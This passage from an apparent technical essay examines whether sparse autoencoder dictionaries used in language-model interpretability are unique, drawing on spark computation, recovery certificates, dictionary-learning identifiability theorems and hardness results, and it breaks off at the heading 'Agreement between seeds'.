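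Such a vector proves that z is the only l1 minimiser. The inner product of y with Dz equals the l1 norm of z. If z′ is another code of the same signal, then Dz′ = Dz, so the inner product of y with Dz′ also equals the l1 norm of z. Each entry of z′ contributes at most its own absolute value to that inner product, so the l1 norm of z′ is at least that of z. The two norms can be equal only if z′ uses no atoms outside S, and in that case z′ = z, because the atoms in S are linearly independent.

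Checking y in the running example takes 38 million multiplications, and a linear program can find such a y if one exists. The certificate also applies to every code that uses the same atoms with the same signs, whatever the sizes of the coefficients. For the non-negative codes of an SAE, the inner products with atoms outside S need only be below 1, and z is then the only minimiser among non-negative codes.

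Joel Tropp's exact recovery condition guarantees that every sign pattern on a set S of atoms has a dual certificate, so l1 minimisation recovers every code that uses only atoms in S. To test it, one projects each atom outside S onto the span of the atoms in S and writes the projection as a combination of those atoms. The condition holds if the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than 1 for every outside atom. With 50 atoms in S, the test takes about two billion multiplications, or around a second on a laptop. The condition holds for every set of k atoms when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the coherence.

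Neither certificate proves that a code is the sparsest one. One counterexample has five unit atoms in four dimensions, namely the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, a = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, h) and b = (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, h), with h ≈ 0.854. The signal (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0) has a code with three nonzero entries, 0.6 for each coordinate vector. The vector y = (1, 1, 1, 0) is a dual certificate for this code, because its inner products with a and b are 0.9 and −0.9. Tropp's condition also holds, because projecting a or b onto the span of e₁, e₂ and e₃ gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to 0.9. But the signal also equals a − b, so it has a code with only two nonzero entries. The absolute values in that code sum to 2, compared with 1.8 for the denser code, so l1 minimisation returns the denser one.

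To prove that a code is the sparsest, we need information about the other dependences in the dictionary. A lower bound on the spark is enough if the code has fewer nonzero entries than half the bound. In the example the spark is 5, so a − b, which has two nonzero entries, is the sparsest code.

The shares aᵢ from the small linear programs give a test that depends on the particular code. Suppose a signal has a k-sparse code on S and another k-sparse code. Their difference is a nullspace vector that uses only atoms in S and at most k others, so the shares of those atoms must sum to at least 1. Therefore, if the shares of the atoms in S plus the k largest shares outside S sum to less than 1, the code on S is the signal's only k-sparse code. This test can certify codes built from well-separated atoms when the bound for the whole dictionary fails.

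The test still can't get far beyond the general ceiling. In the running example, if the diagonal entries of P are all equal, every share is at least 0.019. The test for a 50-sparse code adds 100 shares, so the total is at least 1.9.

An interpretability researcher could run the dual test on every code that an SAE produces for a large sample of text. Each success would show that the SAE's code is the l1 minimiser for its own reconstruction Dz, which may differ from the activation the SAE received. The results would not cover combinations of atoms absent from the sample, and they would not rule out a code with fewer atoms for the same reconstruction.

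## Exact computation on real matrices

NP-hardness doesn't rule out computing the spark of a particular matrix. An exact method also isn't limited to k = 26, as the polynomial-time certificates are in the running example, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

The simplest exact method is enumeration. To prove that every k-sparse code is unique, a computer can test every set of 2k atoms for linear independence. The table gives the number of sets in the running example and the time needed at an optimistic rate of a billion sets per second.

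| k | Atoms per set | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 35 days |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 × 10²² | 850,000 years |
| 32 | 64 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 10¹⁶⁴ years |

Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a million times faster would finish k = 3 in ten months but would still need four million years for k = 4.

### An integer program for spark

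Branch and bound avoids examining most sets individually. It splits the problem into parts, for example the dependent sets that contain atom 7 and those that don't. For each part, a relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of any dependent set in it. The algorithm discards the part if this bound is at least the size of a dependent set already found, and otherwise splits it again. When no parts remain, the size of the smallest set found is the spark. The tree of discarded parts and their bounds proves the result, but it can be exponentially large, which is consistent with complexity theorists' belief that short proofs don't exist in general.

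Tillmann published a branch-and-bound solver for spark in 2019. Earlier exact methods either amounted to enumeration or used reformulations that made the problem's structure hard to exploit, according to a summary of the work by the journal Computational Optimization and Applications (*COAP 2019 Best Paper Prize*).

For each atom j, Tillmann's formulation has a coefficient vⱼ and two variables, uⱼ and wⱼ, that can only be 0 or 1. It minimises the sum of the uⱼ subject to

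Dv = 0, −uⱼ + 2wⱼ ≤ vⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j, and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

If uⱼ = 0, then vⱼ = 0, so the sum of the uⱼ counts the atoms that v uses. Exactly one wⱼ equals 1, which forces the corresponding vⱼ to be 1 and excludes v = 0. This loses no solutions, because we can rescale any nonzero nullspace vector so that its largest entry in absolute value is 1.

This is a mixed-integer program: its constraints are linear, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. The usual relaxation lets those variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program. Setting every wⱼ = 1/n and every uⱼ = 2/n then allows the zero vector again, with an objective of 2. Before any branching, the relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound on the spark above 2, whatever the matrix.

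Solvers strengthen relaxations with cuts, inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. Tillmann's main cuts come from matroid theory. If D has rank m, a basis is a set of m independent atoms. Every dependent set contains an atom outside each basis, so the uⱼ outside any basis must sum to at least 1. There can be exponentially many bases, but a greedy method finds the most violated cut by going through the atoms in decreasing order of uⱼ and keeping each one that is independent of those already kept. This produces the basis with the largest total uⱼ, and therefore the smallest total outside it.

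These cuts don't improve the initial bound in the running example. There are 14,080 atoms outside any basis, so when every uⱼ is 2/n, the values for those atoms sum to 1.72 and no cut is violated. Most of the improvement must come from branching. Once the solver fixes vᵢ = 1 for some atom i, the relaxation minimises the sum of the absolute values of v. This gives a bound of at least 1/aᵢ, where aᵢ is the largest share that atom i can have of the sum of absolute values in a nullspace vector. But in any dictionary of this size, the bound is below 53 for at least one atom, so proving a spark above 100 would require much deeper branching or much stronger cuts.

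The solver also uses l1 minimisation to find small dependent sets early, and it stops exploring a branch as soon as the atoms chosen there become dependent. Another group of cuts uses the positions of the zeros in D. For example, if a row has only three nonzero entries, no nullspace vector can use exactly one of the three corresponding atoms. An SAE decoder is dense, so these cuts would help little.

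In tests published in Computational Optimization and Applications, Tillmann ran the solver on 100 matrices, the largest with well over 1,000 columns. The best version solved 82 of them within an hour each. The commercial solvers Cplex and Gurobi, given the formulation above, solved 66 and 58. On the 18 matrices that no solver finished, the average gap for Tillmann's solver was about 200%. This means the smallest dependent set it found was roughly three times as large as the lower bound it proved, and only the lower bound can be used to certify uniqueness.

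Tillmann also tried fixing each coefficient at 1 in turn and solving n separate sparsest-code problems, but this was slower than the single program.

### Exact restricted isometry constants

*Computing Restricted Isometry Constants via Mixed-Integer Semidefinite Programming* (Gally and Pfetsch, 2016) combines branch and bound with semidefinite programs. To find the smallest factor by which D can multiply the squared length of an s-sparse vector, Gally and Pfetsch minimise the trace of DᵀDX over n × n matrices X with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues, as in the earlier relaxation. They give each atom j a binary variable uⱼ, which replaces the earlier limit on the sum of the absolute values in X. At most s of these variables can be 1, and every entry in column j of X must lie between −uⱼ and uⱼ.

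Gally and Pfetsch prove that the program gives the exact answer even without requiring X to have rank 1. Once the atoms are fixed, the minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix of inner products, and a matrix of rank 1 attains it. Gally and Pfetsch also tighten the relaxation by halving the limits on the off-diagonal entries. Any two diagonal entries sum to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4. The square of the corresponding off-diagonal entry is at most this product, so the entry is at most 1/2 in absolute value.

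The tests covered 63 matrices with 30 to 40 columns, for sets of three to five columns. The geometric mean time was 216 seconds for the lower constant and 118 seconds for the upper one. The solver initially failed on the lower constant of three rank-1 matrices, but runs with other settings confirmed that this constant was zero.

At these sizes, enumeration is faster. The largest test has 142,506 sets, each of five columns out of 30, and a computer can find the eigenvalues for all of them in a few seconds. The experiments are more useful as a check on the polynomial-time relaxations. For the lower constant, which determines uniqueness, the relaxation that limits absolute sums gave on average only about a tenth of the true value. For the upper constant, it was off by about 30%. The penalised relaxation took longer than the exact method and often gave a negative lower bound, which is weaker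 than the trivial bound of zero.

The method doesn't scale to the running example, where X would have 134 million distinct entries. The initial relaxation would also be useless, for the same reason as before. If P is again the projection onto the nullspace, X = P/14,080 satisfies every constraint for s ≥ 2 when the uⱼ can be fractional, and it gives a value of zero.

The solver SCIP-SDP has improved since 2016, but it still starts from a bound of zero. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) describes version 4.0 as considerably faster than version 3.2 on 194 test problems, though its developers had also relaxed the numerical tolerances. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) includes version 4.4.0.

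### Exact nullspace constants

Branch and bound has a clearer advantage for the nullspace constant αₖ, because each set of k atoms takes much longer to evaluate. Evaluating a set means finding the largest share of a nullspace vector's absolute sum that its atoms can hold, which takes 2ᵏ linear programs, one for each pattern of signs.

Cho and Xu (2013), in *Precisely Verifying the Null Space Conditions in Compressed Sensing*, introduced an exact algorithm that tightens upper and lower bounds on αₖ. A later tree search by Cho, Mishra and Xu needs less memory. It computes the share aᵢ of each atom, then builds sets by adding atoms in order from the largest share to the smallest. The share of a finished set can't exceed the share of the atoms already chosen plus the individual shares of the atoms still to be added. For example, with k = 3, if atoms 2 and 5 can together hold 0.30 and atom 6 can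 hold 0.08, no set that adds a later atom to this pair can hold more than 0.38. If the search has already found three atoms that can hold 0.40, it skips all of those sets.

For 20 × 40 Gaussian matrices with k = 5, the tree search was about 86 times faster than enumeration. In 90% of cases it generated fewer than 1.6% of the 658,008 possible sets. The largest matrix for which Cho, Mishra and Xu report an exact α₅ is 320 × 400. It relates the unknown delays on 400 links of a communication network to the total delays measured along 320 paths. The enumeration times for k ≥ 3 are their estimates.

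| k | αₖ | Tree search | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 66 seconds | 9 hours |
| 3 | 0.15 | 10 minutes | 18 days |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.5 hours | 5 years |
| 5 | 0.20 | 24 hours | 400 years |
| 6 | between 0.22 and 0.26 | stopped after a day | 26,000 years |

The savings are enormous, but each additional atom still multiplies the search time by 9 to 16.

An upper bound on αₗ also bounds αₖ for any larger k, because αₖ is then at most k/l times αₗ. In the network example, α₅ is below 0.21, so α₁₁ is below 0.47 and l1 minimisation recovers every 11-sparse code. A sparsity of 11 is more than twice that for which the search finished.

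For larger matrices, Cho, Mishra and Xu report only bounds. The closest in shape to the running example is a 1,024 × 6,144 Gaussian matrix, which has six times as many columns as rows. Computing its individual shares took two and a half days and certified k = 8. For a 512 × 1,024 matrix, a day of tree search raised the certified k from 9 to 10. In the running example with k = 50, evaluating a single set of atoms this way would involve 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sign patterns.

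### Solvers from 2026

Recent exact solvers mostly address problems related to computing spark. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) uses graphics processors to find the best sparse code of one signal faster. *Sparsity-Cone SDP Relaxations and Applications to Variable Fixing for Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses a semidefinite relaxation to decide in advance whether some variables belong in the solution, so Gurobi has less to search. Its tests include sparse regression problems with 500 variables. Such solvers could show how far an SAE's code for a particular activation is from the best one. Computing spark with them would require solving a separate problem for every atom, the approach that Tillmann found slower.

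Sparse principal component analysis, which is equivalent to finding the upper restricted isometry constant, has also advanced. *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA* (2026) uses branch and bound and stops when the gap between its bounds is small enough. *Solving Sparsity Constrained PCA, Regression, and QCQP via the Spartrahedron* (Cifuentes and Li, 2026) uses a semidefinite relaxation that can make branching unnecessary. The relaxation requires that s times the diagonal part of its matrix variable X, minus X, has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix vvᵀ satisfies this condition exactly when v has at most s nonzero entries. So if the relaxation returns a matrix of rank 1, which is easy to check, its solution is the true optimum. In the paper's experiments, which include sparse principal component analysis, this relaxation consistently outperformed earlier semidefinite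 ones.

Cifuentes and Li also apply their method to restricted isometry constants, but it can't prove uniqueness in a dictionary like the running example. For s = 100, P/14,080 again satisfies the constraints and gives a lower bound of zero, unless some diagonal entry of P is below 0.01, and these entries average 0.86. Cifuentes and Li also give a tighter relaxation, but if the diagonal entries of P are all equal, its bound is also zero when s is at least 53.

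No newer solver appears to have computed spark itself for matrices larger than Tillmann's, which have well over 1,000 columns. The running example has more than ten times as many columns, and its nullspace has 14,080 dimensions.

### Rounding can hide a dependence

We might learn little about a trained dictionary even from a perfect spark solver. The atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) are dependent because the third is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. No two are parallel, so the three form a circuit. If we add a fourth atom, (0, 0.6, 0.8), the dictionary has spark 3.

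If the third atom is instead (0.6, 0.8, 10⁻⁷), any three of the four atoms are independent, and the spark is 4, the largest possible value in three dimensions. But the third atom is still redundant for practical purposes, because 0.6 times the first atom plus 0.8 times the second reproduces it with an error of only 10⁻⁷.

Rounding causes changes of this size. Suppose training produced an atom that was exactly proportional to the sum of two others. A computer rounds each of its 2,304 coordinates separately, with a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 0.4% in bfloat16, a compact format common in machine learning. These errors would almost certainly break the exact relation. The stored dictionary could then have full spark even though the three atoms were linearly dependent before rounding. An exact test uses the stored numbers, and its result can depend on their last digits.

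Solvers typically work in floating-point arithmetic and accept constraint violations of up to about 10⁻⁶, so they don't usually answer the exact question. In the example above, the vector (0.6, 0.8, −1, 0) violates Dv = 0 by only 10⁻⁷, so a solver with this tolerance could report a spark of 3 when the true value is 4. Semidefinite solvers need even more care. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* notes that accurate solutions are harder to get for semidefinite programs than for linear ones, and that SCIP-SDP measures errors in absolute terms while the solvers it calls measure them in relative terms.

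### From spark to singular values

It is better to choose a tolerance deliberately. The survey *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (2021) does this for the sparsest code of a signal x by requiring Dz to lie within a distance δ of x. The tolerance δ must be smaller than the length of x, or z = 0 would be a solution. Spark corresponds to x = 0, where every tolerance allows any sufficiently small z, including z = 0, so we must also fix the length of z.

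If v has length 1 and uses only the atoms in a set S, the smallest possible length of Dv is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by those atoms. This value is zero if the atoms are dependent and small if they are nearly dependent. For the first three atoms in the example, it is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ after the change.

Let σₛ be the smallest singular value over all sets of s atoms. The spark is the smallest s for which σₛ = 0. With a tolerance τ, we look for the smallest s for which σₛ ≤ τ. The square of σₛ is the lower restricted isometry factor, so using a tolerance changes the problem from the one Tillmann's solver addresses to the one Gally and Pfetsch solved for matrices with at most 40 columns.

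This number can be far below the spark. A Gaussian matrix the size of the running example has spark 2,305 with probability 1. But a typical set of 2,304 of its columns has a smallest singular value of about 0.0004, and the worst sets have much smaller ones. With a tolerance of 0.001, the number is almost certainly below 2,305.

The right tolerance depends on the reconstruction error, which is usually much larger than any rounding error. Two 50-sparse codes that reproduce an activation to within ε are at most 2ε/σ₁₀₀ apart. If the activation has length 1 and ε is 0.1, σ₁₀₀ must be at least 0.4 to guarantee that the codes are within 0.5 of each other. The earlier bound for random dictionaries guarantees only about 0.06, which allows the codes to be up to 3.2 apart. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would detect redundant atoms but would be almost useless for judging whether codes are stable at this level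 of error.

Showing that a dictionary fails is easier. Dossal, Peyré and Fadili, in *Challenging Restricted Isometry Constants with Greedy Pursuit*, use greedy algorithms to search for sets of columns that are close to dependent. If such a search found 100 atoms in the running example whose submatrix had a smallest singular value of 0.01, a laptop could confirm that value in well under a second, and the dictionary would fail the test at any tolerance of 0.01 or more. If the search found nothing, such a set could still exist.

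## From a fixed dictionary to the dictionary learned from data

So far the dictionary has been a fixed matrix. An SAE's dictionary comes from training, and a different dictionary might represent the same activations just as sparsely. A high spark doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that no signal has two k-sparse codes in D.

### Data that fit only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a theorem that does exclude rival dictionaries. For any k < n, there is a set of k·C(n, k)² k-sparse codes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from n, that can be used with every dictionary D that has n columns and spark(D) > 2k. If another matrix B with n columns also has a k-sparse code for every signal D produces from this set, then B is D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

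The theorem assumes that D satisfies the spark condition and that the codes are varied enough. Unlike an earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, it assumes nothing about the spark of B.

The proof is short for k = 1. Let each of n codes contain a single 1, so that the signals are the atoms of D. Each atom must then be a multiple of some column of B. Two atoms can't be multiples of the same column, because they would be parallel and spark(D) would be 2. The n atoms therefore match the n columns of B one to one.

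For larger k, Hillar and Sommer place k·C(n, k) codes on each set of k atoms and choose the coefficients so that any k of these codes are linearly independent. B has only C(n, k) sets of k columns, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of the signals from each set of atoms share a set of columns in B. Those k signals span the space spanned by their atoms, so the k columns span the same space. Intersecting such spaces isolates the atoms. With k = 2, for example, the plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ only in the line through d₁, and an induction shows that this line contains a column of B.

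For k = 50 in the running example, C(n, k) is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁶, and the theorem requires about 10²⁹⁴ codes. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 codes on each set are enough with probability 1, but the total is still 8 × 10¹⁴⁷ codes.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theorem to noisy signals and to data that use only some sets of atoms. In their family of sets, every atom must belong to the same number r of sets, and the sets that contain a given atom must have no other atom in common. For instance, one can arrange 16,384 atoms in a 128 × 128 grid and use its rows and columns as the family for k = 128, since each atom is the only one that its row and column share. For k = 50, one can arrange the atoms in a circle and use all 16,384 runs of 50 consecutive atoms.

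The second condition rules out the earlier example in which "dog" never appears without "animal". Every set containing the "dog" atom would also contain the "animal" atom, so the two could not be separated.

Their theorem also covers rival dictionaries with more columns than the original, which is useful because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Each extra column lowers the guaranteed number of recovered atoms by at most r − 1. On the grid, where r = 2, a rival dictionary with 100 extra columns must still contain at least 16,284 of the original atoms. If it reproduces the signals only to within a small distance ε, it contains approximations of these atoms, with errors proportional to ε.

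### Checking the two premises

Deciding whether spark(D) > 2k is coNP-complete, but Garfinkle and Hillar need only a weaker condition to recover the dictionary. The atoms in any two sets of the family, taken together, must be linearly independent. Suppose five atoms are the coordinate vectors e₁ to e₅, the sixth is e₁ + e₃ + e₅, and each signal uses two neighbouring atoms in the circular order from 1 to 6. Atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are dependent, so the spark is 4 and the condition spark(D) > 2k fails for k = 2. But no two pairs of neighbours together form this set, so enough data of this kind still determine the dictionary.

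This weaker premise is easy to check when the family is small. The 16,384 runs of 50 neighbours form about 134 million pairs, and each pair requires one rank computation on at most 100 atoms. Checking them all takes around 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is feasible on a graphics card.

The difficulty now lies in the premise about the codes. Sorting a dataset's codes by the atoms they use is quick, but each set in the family must have more than (k − 1)·C(n, k) codes, or 8 × 10¹⁴⁷ in the running example. By comparison, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on 500 million tokens in *Position*. Any k of the codes on a set must also be linearly independent, which means that the matrix of coefficients for all the codes on that set has full spark. Testing for full spark is coNP-complete in general.

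Garfinkle and Hillar describe their conditions as a procedure that can confirm uniqueness but is not efficient in general. Even the constant that relates ε to the error in the atoms can take exponentially long to compute. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and nobody knows how many signals are needed. Hillar and Sommer report computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their bounds require. A dataset with fewer than 10¹⁴⁷ codes may still determine its dictionary, but this theorem can't be used to prove it.

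It can be easy to show that a sample does not determine its dictionary. If atom d₁ appears in the sample's codes only when d₂ does, as with "dog" and "animal", then d₁ + c·d₂ can replace d₁. For an SAE, a small enough c keeps the codes non-negative. A computer can look for such pairs by counting how often each of the 134 million pairs of atoms occurs together.

### Finding the best dictionary is NP-hard

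Even when the data determine the dictionary, it still has to be computed. Given a matrix Y whose columns are the signals, the task is to find a dictionary D with n columns and a matrix of codes Z such that DZ = Y and Z has as few nonzero entries as possible. Tillmann (2014) proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that this problem is strongly NP-hard, even when n = m.

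Spark is irrelevant in that case because D must be invertible if the signals span the whole space and n = m. Every signal then has exactly one code, and Z = D⁻¹Y. The hardness comes from an older problem, matrix sparsification, which is to find an invertible matrix B that minimizes the number of nonzero entries in BY. The inverse of the best B is the best dictionary. McCormick proved matrix sparsification NP-hard in the 1983 thesis that also discusses smallest dependent sets.

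For example, let Y have the rows (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which contain five nonzero entries. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which contain three. The corresponding dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each of the three signals is one of these atoms. With two rows the best combination is obvious, but in general there are too many combinations to try them all.

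Tillmann shows that the smallest number of nonzero entries is also hard to approximate. For any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of 2^((log m)^(1−ε)) of the minimum unless deterministic algorithms can solve every NP problem in quasi-polynomial time. The recent algorithms for 3-SAT don't affect this assumption. Tillmann left open whether the problem stays hard when the objective is the l1 norm of the codes or when the dictionary may leave a reconstruction error.

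Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, study a version that allows reconstruction error, in which the sparsity k is fixed and the goal is to minimise the total squared error. They prove this problem NP-hard even for two atoms and k = 1, where the task is to choose two lines through the origin that minimise the total squared distance from each signal to the nearer line. The problem is close to training a TopK SAE, whose encoder keeps the k largest entries of its output and sets the rest to zero.

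Their reduction starts from the densest cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so as to maximise the number of edges between the groups divided by the product of the groups' sizes. Each vertex becomes a signal with one coordinate per edge, equal to 1 or −1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. One more coordinate has the same huge value in every signal, so any good code must have a coefficient very close to 1, once the atoms are scaled suitably. Each signal is then approximated by one of two points, and the best grouping of the signals around two points gives the densest cut.

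In this example, checking that 1-sparse codes are unique is trivial, since the two atoms only have to point in different directions. Finding the best code for a given dictionary is also trivial. The problem becomes hard when the dictionary and the codes must be chosen together. A better dictionary may therefore exist even when an SAE has a low training loss and its codes are provably unique.

### Recovery when the codes are random

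Polynomial-time algorithms can recover the dictionary if the codes follow a suitable random model. Spielman, Wang and Wright proved this in 2012 for square, invertible dictionaries. If D is invertible, the rows of Y span the same space as the rows of Z. If the codes are also sparse and random, the rows of Z are the sparsest vectors in that space. Finding the sparsest vector in a subspace is the spark problem, which is hard in general, but here linear programs based on l1 minimisation solve it. Their guarantee allows about √n nonzero entries per code.

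In 2014, Arora, Ge and Moitra extended recovery to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Signals that share an atom tend to have larger inner products, so their algorithm compares signals in pairs, groups those that seem to share an atom, and estimates the atom from the group. The dictionary must have low coherence, and k can be at most a constant times 1/(μ log n). If that constant is 1, the limit on k is below 1 for a random dictionary with the running example's dimensions and a coherence of 0.12.

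In 2015, Barak, Kelner and Steurer used semidefinite programming to handle much denser codes. When the number of atoms is at most a constant times the number of dimensions, their algorithm takes time n^O(log n/log(1/τ)), where τ is the fraction of nonzero entries in a code. This running time is polynomial if τ is at most n^(−c) for some fixed c > 0. With 50 active atoms out of 16,384, the ratio of logarithms is only 1.7, but the exponent is that ratio times a constant that the O-notation leaves unspecified.

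These theorems don't contradict the hardness results, because the signals in Tillmann's reduction don't come from random codes. But a user can't easily tell whether a language model's activations come from such codes. The theorems limit how strongly the use of one atom can depend on the use of another, and they assume that positive and negative coefficients cancel on average. SAE coefficients are never negative, and features such as "dog" and "animal" are strongly dependent. Testing the assumptions directly would require the true codes, and finding those requires the true dictionary. Testing codes from a learned dictionary instead would be circular, because it would assume that the learned dictionary is correct.

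Song and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which the assumptions do hold. They drew a Gaussian dictionary with 8 rows and 16 atoms and generated 50,000 signals, each from three randomly chosen atoms with Gaussian coefficients. The spark is 9 with probability 1, which exceeds the threshold of 6. There are 560 sets of three atoms, so each set has about 89 signals on average, and Hillar and Sommer's random version needs only four. Only one dictionary of this size can therefore give all the signals 3-sparse codes. A TopK SAE learned atoms with an average absolute cosine of 0.97 to the true ones, but the average for a standard SAE with an l1 penalty was 0.63, even though its data also determined the dictionary.

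### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues also propose a way to establish the spark condition without computing the spark. They argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards exact sparsity, zero reconstruction error and a round-trip property, meaning that encoding the signal Dz gives back the code z. They then prove that the round-trip property implies spark(D) > 2k.

That last step is correct, and it holds for any encoder E that assigns one code to each signal. Suppose E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse code z. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ represent the same signal, then

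z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′.

So D never maps two k-sparse codes to the same signal, which is equivalent to spark(D) > 2k.

The round-trip property is difficult to establish because it must hold for every k-sparse code. To derive it from the results of training, Song and colleagues assume that the SAE reconstructs all the training signals exactly and that every k-sparse code is the code of some training signal. If z = E(x) for a training signal x, exact reconstruction gives Dz = x, so E(Dz) = E(x) = z. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second assumption on a finite dataset. It is false for every finite dataset, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes.

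*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) omits the assumption that the codes vary, and describes the uniqueness result as following from exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error alone. Its theorem on recovering atoms in a fixed order also applies the result without this assumption. The assumption is needed because a single signal, for example, could never determine a whole dictionary.

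Sparsity and perfect reconstruction on the training signals do not guarantee that sparse codes are unique. Take the atoms a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0, 0, 1) and d = (1, 1, −1), with k = 2, and train on the signals a + c = (1, 0, 1) and b + d = (1, 2, −1). These signals are linearly independent, so some linear encoder maps the first to the code (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second to (0, 1, 0, 1). The SAE then has exactly 2-sparse codes, uses all its atoms and makes no reconstruction error. But a + b = c + d, so the signal (1, 1, 0) has two 2-sparse codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The spark is 4, and uniqueness fails even for non-negative codes.

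More data would not fix the argument, because the usual SAE encoders can't have the round-trip property when n > m and k ≥ 2. For each active atom i, such an encoder outputs wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a row of the encoder matrix W and bᵢ is a bias. Suppose this output equals zᵢ for every code that uses atoms i and j. Changing zⱼ must leave the output unchanged, so wᵢ·dⱼ = 0. Changing zᵢ must change the output by the same amount, so wᵢ·dᵢ = 1. If this is true for all pairs of atoms, WD is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. This is impossible, because W has only m columns and so WD has rank at most m, which is less than n.

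The reasoning applies to TopK encoders and the threshold encoders of Gemma Scope, and it requires only positive coefficients. To have the round-trip property, an encoder would have to compute codes less linearly, for instance by solving an optimisation problem for each signal.

Tests on samples would reveal little about such an encoder. The round trip always succeeds on the codes of perfectly reconstructed training signals, since DE(x) = x implies E(DE(x)) = E(x). Randomly generated codes are a better test but are very unlikely to reveal a dependence. Suppose 100 atoms in the running example form a circuit and all smaller sets of atoms are independent. A 50-sparse code can share its signal with another such code because of this circuit only if all its atoms belong to the circuit and its coefficients have exactly the right proportions. The probability that 50 random atoms all fall among those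 100 is below 10⁻¹¹⁷.

Checking the property for all codes is coNP-hard if the encoder can be any polynomial-time program. Let D be the n × n identity matrix and k = n. Let the encoder return each signal unchanged, except that it returns zero when the signal encodes a satisfying assignment for a given logical formula, with 1 for true and 2 for false. The encoder then has the round-trip property exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. As with spark, failure has a short proof, but no short proof of success is known in general, so checking this property instead of spark doesn't remove the difficulty.

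### Spark as a condition on the model

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, make the spark condition part of the model. A model consists of a dictionary D and a distribution of codes z, which are random and unobserved and produce the activations Dz. The model is identifiable if every other permitted model that produces the same distribution of activations has the same dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling.

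Suppose each model pairs a dictionary D satisfying spark(D) > 2k with a distribution over k-sparse codes that gives every set of k atoms a positive probability and the coefficients a continuous distribution. All such models are identifiable. The proof compares two dictionaries D and D′ that produce the same activations. Each is injective on k-sparse codes, so a function τ converts the D-code of each activation into its D′-code. Because both dictionaries are linear, τ is too, and a combinatorial argument about k-dimensional subspaces shows that τ can only reorder and rescale the coefficients.

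Unlike the recovery theorems, this result does not require atoms to occur independently. Squires and Ravikumar compare it with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coefficients instead of sparse ones. In that setting, the linear structure alone allows τ to be any invertible linear map, and only assumptions about the distribution, such as independent and non-Gaussian coefficients, can narrow the possibilities.

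The theorem avoids the enormous counts in the finite theorems because it concerns the exact distribution of activations, not a sample. It doesn't give a method for finding the dictionary either. It also requires every set of k atoms to have positive probability, which is a strong condition. The condition fails if "dog" never occurs without "animal", however much text one collects.

Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAEs impose no spark condition and so lack this guarantee, but that one can check for identifiability after training. Hillar and Sommer's argument suggests that if a learned dictionary has spark(D) > 2k and the distribution of codes satisfies the conditions above, every rival with n columns and k-sparse codes must be equivalent to it, whatever the rival's own spark. The spark condition could therefore be left out of training and tested once at the end, but testing it is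 the same coNP-complete problem.

Imposing the spark condition during training would achieve little because, as Garfinkle and Hillar note, almost every matrix with at least 2k rows already satisfies it. When there is reconstruction error, a useful constraint would be a lower bound on σ₂ₖ, the smallest singular value over all sets of 2k atoms, but σ₂ₖ is also NP-hard to compute.

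## What has been tested on sparse autoencoders

Nobody can yet certify that a dictionary like the running example is canonical, so researchers measure things that are easier to compute. Most often they train the same SAE again from a different seed, the number that sets its random initial weights, and compare the two dictionaries.

This comparison can refute uniqueness. Suppose two dictionaries of n atoms both give k-sparse codes for the same activations with error at most ε. If their atoms differ, sparsity k and error ε do not determine the dictionary. In the running example, comparing every atom of one dictionary with every atom of the other takes 268 million cosines, which a graphics card can compute in seconds. The refutation applies only at that error level, because a third dictionary might be the only one to achieve a much smaller error.

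Two dictionaries are useful evidence against uniqueness only if their atoms differ substantially. An SAE always leaves some error, and turning one atom by a tiny angle hardly changes that error, so exact uniqueness never holds. A more useful claim is that all dictionaries with error at most ε have nearly the same atoms. Spark cannot be inferred from comparing dictionaries, since two very different ones can both have full spark.

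### Agreement between seeds

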